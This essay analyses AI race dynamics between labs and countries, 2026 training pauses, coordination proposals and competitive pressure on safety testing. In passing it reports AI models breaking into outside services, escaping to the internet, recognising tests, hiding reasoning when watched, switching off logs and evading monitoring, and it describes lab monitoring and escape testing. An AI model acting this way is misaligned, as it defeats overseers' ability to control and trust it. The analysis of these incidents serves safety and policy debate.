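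The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival, so fear of losing cannot by itself create a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise how much trust each side needs, as in the example where 0 became −2.

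Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a similar threshold for two countries in their study for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second 2. If both countries are cautious, they have equal chances of being first and can expect 6 each. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first to three quarters and can expect 8, minus its loss from the danger it creates for both. If that loss is 1, it can expect 7 and has reason to speed up. If the loss is 3, it can expect 5 and would rather stay cautious as long as the other does.

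Grace's argument is therefore correct only for a developer who thinks the danger is above the threshold, and developers disagree about the danger. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. A lab that puts the risk at 20% would like everyone to pause, but a rival that puts it at 2% would gain by building even if everyone else stopped. At least in the LessWrong post's model, where the danger is the same whoever builds, the worried lab then does better to build too, so one confident lab can keep several worried ones building.

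People may also disagree about how much winning is worth. One reader of the LessWrong post observed that superintelligence built quickly could spare a decision-maker from ageing and death. An executive who believes this might want to win almost as much as he fears disaster, which would put his threshold near 50%.

A company may also bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster it causes. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost far more. An accident that killed a million strangers would cost a lab at most everything it owns. Human extinction would also kill the lab's executives, so Grace's argument applies more strongly to extinction than to smaller catastrophes.

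### From countries to companies

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for an American race to superintelligence fails on its own assumptions. Supporters of the race think the first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, and a country that loses control of its system will face something stronger than any army. Even if the country keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow its democracy. A country that cares mainly about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. This makes the race an assurance game, in which each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

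They also show why such a country might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. But if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government would hold back.

Only part of this argument applies to companies. Like countries, they risk losing control of the AI they build. But a company such as OpenAI doesn't have to worry that a rival such as Anthropic will bomb its data centres, and winning a race for customers would bring it revenue rather than military supremacy.

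Inspections may also be harder to arrange between labs. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could police a superintelligence project because it would look different from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Frontier labs sell general models to millions of people and also use them to speed up their own research, so an inspector might struggle to tell a training run for a better chatbot from a step towards superintelligence.

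The players in these games choose only once, but companies release models again and again, so a lab that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. Two labs could each promise to stay slow for as long as the other does, and to race permanently after the first breach. Abraham and colleagues show that such threats can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the players can detect cheating and don't know which round is the last. But the researchers also assume that the game ends when somebody develops artificial general intelligence. The closer the labs think they are to it, the less future cooperation they have to lose, so they are most tempted to cheat when the danger may be greatest.

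All of this concerns slowing down together. To find out when a country would pause while its rival raced, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A country that pauses is slower but may still win. Take two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The formulas in this preprint then give three ranges:

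- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in an assurance game.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does.

To pause alone, a country therefore has to fear catastrophe more than five times as much as it would to join a mutual pause. These figures depend heavily on the 15%, a rough estimate from expert surveys. The model also assumes that pausing removes all danger from a country's own system. In the models of the RAND study and the LessWrong post, by contrast, a developer never gains by pausing while its rival builds, because pausing alone does not reduce the risk.

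In Roussel and colleagues' model, a company with a comfortable lead may also pause alone. It expects the laggard to race but is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a similar position. Participants recruited online played companies in a two-player technology race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development after seeing each other's last choice and current progress. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. The main finding, given in the title, agrees with the model's prediction about laggards. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt those who had been careful.

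### Talking a race into existence

In an assurance game, a rumour can start a race. In the earlier version of the game, slowing down is the better choice if the rival is at least 50% likely to slow down too. A lab that puts this probability at 60% slows down. Then its managers read that the rival is going all out, lower their estimate to 40%, and start to race. The rival sees this and races too. Each lab now has good evidence that the other is racing, though neither would have raced without the rumour.

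This could not happen in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab races whatever it believes about its rival. Someone convinced that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma can therefore dismiss the worry about rumours without contradicting themselves. But hostile talk can also do harm by increasing enmity. In the example from *Racing to the Precipice*, a rise in enmity from 0.25 to 0.8 cut the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.25.

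In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assess the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. They thought the description had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Talk of a race has since increased. Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) describes how leading labs at first presented AI as a benefit to all humanity, then increasingly as a contest between nations. She argues that this wins government support at home but gives China a reason to join a dangerous race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology companies promote the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional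 hearings, and that some use it to oppose regulation. The article draws on research that its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his earlier warning.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Meanwhile, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how strong the other is. Outsiders therefore can't be sure that China is holding back, and a country that is behind has little reason to advertise its plans.

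American AI labs really are racing each other. Google sped up after ChatGPT appeared, and a rival who predicted this was right. Once both labs are racing, neither can end the race by calling it something else, though they might still agree to slow down.

A reader of Grace's Trojan horse essay remarked that "race" can also mean either an arms race, in which each side tries to keep up with the other, or a running race, in which the first to cross the finish line wins. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may have no finish line, and they admit that being first may bring little advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. Without a finish line, a lab that falls three months behind can catch up later, and staff who talk as if there were one will overestimate how much their lab would lose by slowing down alone.

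### A company is not one person

These models treat each company or country as one person with one set of preferences, which Roussel and colleagues list among the limitations of their own work. They note that an American government facing an election may choose its own short-term gain over the country's long-term interest. The RAND study leaves companies out, assuming that each country decides how fast its firms go.

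The same problem arises inside a lab. Suppose a company would be best off if it and its rival both slowed down, and its directors trust the rival to do so. The head of a product team may still push for an early launch because her promotion depends on it. If nobody overrules her, the company will race even though it would do better by slowing down. In another lab, racing may be the profitable choice, but the few researchers who know how to run the training may refuse. A payoff table with one number for the whole company doesn't show either conflict.

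Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They find this implausible but assume it to study a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. An engineer who has learned that any company in her employer's position must race may stop suggesting delays. Her managers then hear fewer objections and conclude the staff are content with the pace.

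A safety level of 0.25 likewise results from many separate decisions about which tests to run, which warnings to pass on and who signs the release. The tester who found that her lab's AI model sometimes switched off its own log makes one of those decisions. *Racing to the Precipice* treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent her refusal to sign.

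## Have AI companies ever slowed down, alone or by agreement?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their AI training in the summer of 2026, although no rival had promised to do the same. A frontier lab can therefore stop, at least for a while. It is less clear how long a lab could stay stopped while its competitors continued, or whether it would stop before something went wrong.

### Promises with an exit

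In 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary commitment on AI safety. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, saying that leading companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". As she described it, the promise made no exception for competitors' actions, but each company decided for itself what counted as sufficient mitigation.

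In 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. The exception allowed OpenAI to relax those requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's, to avoid a race to the bottom. But if every lab followed this rule, safeguards could still weaken across the industry, with each lab staying only a little stricter than the least careful one. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

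With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this the removal of "a core safety commitment". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The commitment therefore no longer applies when the race is close, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that developers will cut the most corners.

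Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay of 30 November, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Only the first reason is about competition. The other two would still apply if every rival agreed to halt, so Amodei is partly defending a choice to continue, not just describing a company that cannot stop.

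### The stops of 2026

In the five months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and several other services in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had five notable stoppages between them. Two affected *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Another affected *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
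|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
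| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's planned October release | Open-ended when announced |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks |

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each piece of work separately before letting it resume. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*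 (2026). OpenAI later said it started the largest run on 28 August.

Sam Altman announced the pause on X. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that he wanted the whole industry to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI had acted on its own. He told the press that no single event had led to the decision. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that researchers had seen capabilities rise faster than expected, along with varying degrees of misalignment. OpenAI's statement attributes the decision only to "we", so it is hard to tell whether safety staff proposed the pause or learned of it from their managers.

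The pause held back OpenAI's researchers. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also moved researchers to safety work. Mia Glaese, one of its research leaders, said that OpenAI would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

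Customers hardly had to wait for Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, 16 days after it announced the pause. Rodriguez objects that Astra's good behaviour in tests proved little, because about half the time it could tell that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. During the pause OpenAI had secured its research systems and extended its monitoring, but its testers still had no reliable way to tell whether Astra was safe to release.

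The second pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI ordered the pause and also decided when it was safe to end it. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found several unknown flaws for it to fix. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later said that an earlier review had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

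Anthropic's August pause followed three break-ins it had disclosed on 30 July and a fourth incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. By 31 August it had resumed outside hacking tests and most reinforcement learning, but some higher-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better detector, according to the Russian report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Mills and Sabin noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails.

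That pause did not visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. On 19 November it completed the largest stock market flotation on record, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Investors had much else to consider, and a few weeks' delay to some training environments may have mattered little. Still, the case is evidence against the prediction that any pause will drive away capital.

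Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days after the flotation and said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The extra time was for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and improving its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects. The company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Customers kept all the models they already had, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and smaller research projects continued.

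Other labs had similar accidents. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a security test, and that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Google disclosed the break-ins in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. KTVU mentions no training pause at either company. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse release over safety and security concerns, but he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

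### How good are the brakes?

A worried employee could take these stops as evidence that labs are able and willing to stop even without a promise from their rivals, or as evidence that labs stop only for a few weeks and only after an accident.

Three of the five stops came after an AI system had accessed something it should not have. OpenAI could have made the first one earlier, because it already had monitoring tools that could detect what a model intended to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted, according to 杨, that the company had not used these tools in the evaluation that went wrong because it had underestimated the model.

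OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a lab can act on a warning. The company had planned to sell the model within weeks, but withheld it after its researchers voiced concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic's November delay was also a precaution. Both decisions came after a summer of break-ins and public alarm, so they do not show what either company would have done in a quieter year.

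No stop on the list lasted as long as the six-month pause that researchers requested in 2023. Amodei nonetheless called six weeks substantial, because only a few months often separate the leading American labs and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A measure published by OpenAI, which tracks how well models predict text after pretraining, gives some support to his view. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's models have improved on this measure about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If Anthropic's models improve at a similar rate, six weeks of progress in 2026 equals about ten months at the earlier pace. Anthropic loses less than that from the delay, since its smaller projects can still find better methods while the big run is on hold.

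Rodriguez expects pauses to become harder. If OpenAI stops for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. A competitor whose AI systems could do all of its research might get several months' work done in that time. OpenAI says its agents already put in about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. The automation that makes a pause more valuable for safety would therefore also put a company that paused alone further behind.

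OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their training within the same two months of the summer, without any agreement, so neither faced a rival working at full speed the whole time. The pauses were therefore not a severe test of whether a lab will hold back while a competitor advances. No leading lab is known to have paused for six months while a close competitor passed it.

When a manager says "we can't stop", an employee can therefore ask how long a stop the manager means. OpenAI paused for two weeks and released its flagship soon afterwards, so the claim is false for a stop of that length, which is what the tester in the invented case wanted. It is doubtful for two months, which is only a little longer than Anthropic's planned delay, and it might be true for a year.

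### Who can order a stop

How much gets stopped depends on who or what orders the stop. At Anthropic, software can end a single task. If the software detects a model probing its surroundings aggressively or trying to reach the internet without permission, the software blocks the action, ends the task and notifies a person.

At OpenAI, employees well below the chief executive can pause a particular run without first proving that anything is wrong. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

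Astra's launch apparently followed the opposite rule. If Rodriguez's account is accurate, the release went ahead even though the testers were unsure. Whoever decides on a launch can treat a doubtful test result as only advice, whereas a doubtful alert during training can stop the run.

Executives and directors make the larger decisions. OpenAI's chief executive announced the August pause, and Amodei presented the November delay. Since 2024, the safety committee of OpenAI's board has had the authority to delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. Earlier versions of Anthropic's scaling policy left the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

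Reporting lines can weaken or strengthen these powers. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that checked its models for catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat, a spokesperson denied this and said research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Whichever account is right, a specialist who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has to persuade Jain, who may have to persuade Altman. The researchers whose concerns stopped GPT-6.1 Astra persuaded somebody with the power to withdraw it.

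### Slowing down together

In June, Anthropic proposed a collective slowdown, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). The next month, more than 1,200 AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The chief executives began discussing a slowdown publicly on 12 September, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

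The labs agreed most readily to embedded evaluators, a step that doesn't slow any of them down. Amodei wants the evaluators to have "employee-like access" so that they can judge a lab's safety practices independently. They could find out whether a lab was keeping a promise to go slowly, but so far the labs have made no such promise to one another. The evaluators' reports might be enough to slow the labs in an assurance game, where each lab would slow down if it were sure the others would too, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by racing whatever the others do.

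The Center for AI Safety noted that by late September, AI companies were also discussing whether to audit each other. Rivals have the knowledge to do this well, but they could also gain from learning each other's trade secrets and delaying each other's products, which is a reason to prefer outside auditors.

American competition law makes a direct agreement risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models would limit what their customers could buy. Acting for safety may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. AI workers make a similar argument about the race. The Supreme Court rejected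 the engineers' argument because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

A lab that slows down alone makes no agreement, so it does not face this antitrust problem. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Shared technical standards are often lawful, but one that required every lab to stop training at a certain point would look a lot like an agreement to limit output. Clear permission from Congress or a regulator to coordinate a slowdown would let the labs find out how much of their reluctance comes from antitrust law rather than the wish to win.

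On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. These measures may reveal whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but they don't limit how fast it can train its next model.

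### A speed limit based on prediction

Pachocki made a more technical proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *log-perplexity* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

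OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores from GPT-3.5 onwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model began solving open mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

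There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain's fitted trend for OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The recent trend is uncertain because OpenAI published scores for only 13 models, most of which predate the faster decline.

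Labs are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 99. One splits the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.99, the same as GPT-3.5. The other splits it into 130 tokens and scores 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the labs would still need a common test, and OpenAI's private code could hardly serve as one.

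OpenAI admits that perplexity has other weaknesses. Labs train on different data, perplexity does not correspond directly to the tasks a model can do, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers can become more capable without its perplexity improving. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its products. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computing power would not limit.

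Pachocki conceded that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The disclosure is therefore a small unilateral sacrifice that might persuade a rival to trust OpenAI. It could also backfire if a lab learns from the scores that a rival is close, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts. No other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when The Vanguard USA reported it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic would accept a shared cap now that it has public shareholders.

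### A law that could stop a lab

In his November essay, Amodei set out what a federal law might contain. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help develop more capable successors, and control the pace of development more generally.

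Under this proposal, a regulator could order a lab to stop even if its model had not harmed anyone. According to Ortutay, Amodei wants to keep labs from training or releasing a model above a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match. Mathur reports that the power would cover internal training and use as well as commercial releases if the risks were unacceptable.

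A stop order of this kind is a checkpoint that a company can pass as soon as it shows that its model is safe. Rodriguez likes the logic but doubts that current tests are good enough. She also notes that a checkpoint usually takes effect when a model is already close to dangerous, by which time somebody could steal it or it might try to escape. Amodei's requirement to assess risks before training would partly address this problem, but that assessment would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no model to test yet.

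If testers cannot tell whether a model is safe, as Rodriguez says happened with Astra, a law that requires the company to prove safety would stop the release, while one that requires the regulator to prove danger would allow it. "Unacceptable risk" could mean either, and lobbyists would have good reason to fight over which meaning applies. Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member, has already accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

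Amodei writes in his essay that after Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will experiment on its own with waiting 14 days before using that model to help develop a more powerful one, IANS reports. He suggests that a law binding all the labs start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

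## How does competition reach an individual's daily work?

A rival's launch usually reaches a lab employee as a change to her own schedule, and she may never discuss the rival with anyone. Executives hear of the launch and bring their own release forward. A product manager then shortens the schedule, and a tester who expected three weeks with the new model gets one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give staff time that no manager could take back in response to a rival.

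Much of what researchers know about this chain comes from interviews with staff who raise concerns about AI products. Most of those interviews took place before the current race between frontier labs, and they dealt more with biased or unfair systems than with catastrophes. But the interviewees worked under launch dates, sales targets and product managers, as lab staff do now.

### The launch date comes first

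*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on making AI products fair and accountable at technology companies with at least 6,000 employees. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may be missing the people whose employers control them most tightly.

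Most interviewees found engineers and product managers friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. One woman, whom the researchers call Sam, remembered that the usual answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." She added that nobody was hostile. Leaders had set the dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fairness test.

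Product teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, often after they had trained the model. A week before launch, a reviewer could no longer change the design's direction and could only ask for a delay. Gabriel, who reviewed products at a large company, thought early contact would remove most of the anger, and he wondered why teams came to him so late. One likely reason is that a team in a hurry puts off whatever might slow it down.

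When a launch date is fixed, testing loses the most time because it comes last. Suppose a lab plans ten weeks of training and six weeks of testing. If training overruns by four weeks and the launch date doesn't change, only two weeks remain for testing. No manager chose to cut testing or decided that two weeks were enough.

### Nine days for GPT-4o

A rival's plans can affect how long staff work and how much time they have for each task. OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get in ahead of Google, and that safety staff had nine days to assess the model, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to check their results.

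Employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the testing team said the safety tests had been squeezed into a week but were complete. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff.

According to the Journal, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI's safety report, published that August, rated the risk from persuasion "medium", a level at which its rules still allowed a release. So longer testing probably would not have blocked the model, but the staff could not have known this when they finished.

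In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation does speed up tests that people already know how to run, since a computer can run a model through ten thousand set questions overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which testers find by spending time with a model.

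Outsiders can't easily measure how much a lab has shortened its testing. A lab can run a long evaluation on an early version of a model and a short one on the version it sells, then describe either as its testing period. The length of testing is also a poor measure of its quality. A few more weeks of the same tests would not have helped with Astra if it could recognise them as tests.

### Advice without a veto

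A tester with a bad result still needs someone to act on it. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about what happened to such concerns, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven worked on it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several companies, a full-time team formed only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were already on their way to customers.

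The interviewees' employers mostly reacted to bad press or legal pressure. Some interviewees used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. This tactic works when the likely harm would make the news soon. It is less useful against a risk that may take years to become visible, or one that every competitor is also taking.

Rakova and colleagues also took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, which led them to recommend that people at several levels of a company be able to veto a release. When an adviser can only object, a manager weighs her objection against what the company would lose by delaying, and a rival's launch increases that loss. The same finding can therefore stop a product before the rival's launch but not after it. If the adviser has a veto, the manager has to satisfy her whatever the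 rival does, though he may try to have her replaced.

Morgan, a former engineer whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that sometimes no vice president would defend her team when it got in the way of a launch, because senior people gained nothing by doing so. Siva, a director at a large company, had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely surfaced, but academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. That figure includes auditors who had this happen only once, so it does not measure how often clients reject advice.

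Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls this condition "ethics suppression", meaning that a company has ethical oversight on paper but the oversight has little effect on decisions. It differs from ethics washing, in which a company uses ethical language mainly to look good, because the people doing the oversight may be sincere and their managers may wish them well. He compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and found that each had visible ethics teams with mostly advisory powers and less time for review as competition grew.

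Frimpong's evidence does not show that competition weakened oversight. He worked alone from public documents and press reports, and interviewed nobody. The four companies he chose had already had public disputes about AI ethics, and all faced strong competition. He had no company to test his claim against that faced little competition or whose reviewers kept their authority. At Microsoft he found little visible conflict but still concluded that oversight was at risk, so it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against his idea. The study is more useful as a source of questions for insiders.

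### Whose job is it?

An employee may also fail to object because she cannot see what her work will become. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for considering how AI systems might cause harm. The engineers often thought that considering such harms was outside their power or responsibility, because they built only one component. Someone else had chosen the data, and others would know the customer and decide how to use the component.

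Modern software could not be built without some division of this kind. Dividing work also saves time, because ten teams can work on ten pieces at once, so a company in a race has a strong reason to divide it further. Many technology firms use the Agile method, in which developers break each task into the smallest possible units and release results often.

At an AI lab, one team might improve a model's ability to write code while another gives it internet access and a third makes it ask the user for permission less often. Each change may pass its own test, but together they produce a system that can write a program and run it against a stranger's computer without asking. Unless a fourth team tests the combination, the lab may miss this danger even though every engineer honestly reports that her part was safe.

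Responsibility for ethics work can also be unclear. An interviewee told Rakova and colleagues that raising a new concern at work immediately prompted the question "Whose job is this?" In Frimpong's interpretation, responsibility at Google was spread across engineering, legal, policy, product and research staff, which made ethical issues more visible but left nobody with enough authority to settle a dispute.

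### What the company rewards

Companies often guide their staff with a "North Star" metric, a single number, such as monthly users, that every team should help to raise. Dave, who worked on user safety, told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals got in the way of doing a good job, no matter how much people wanted to do one. Early in his career, someone had advised him that getting the chief executive to adopt one ethical measure among these metrics would change everything.

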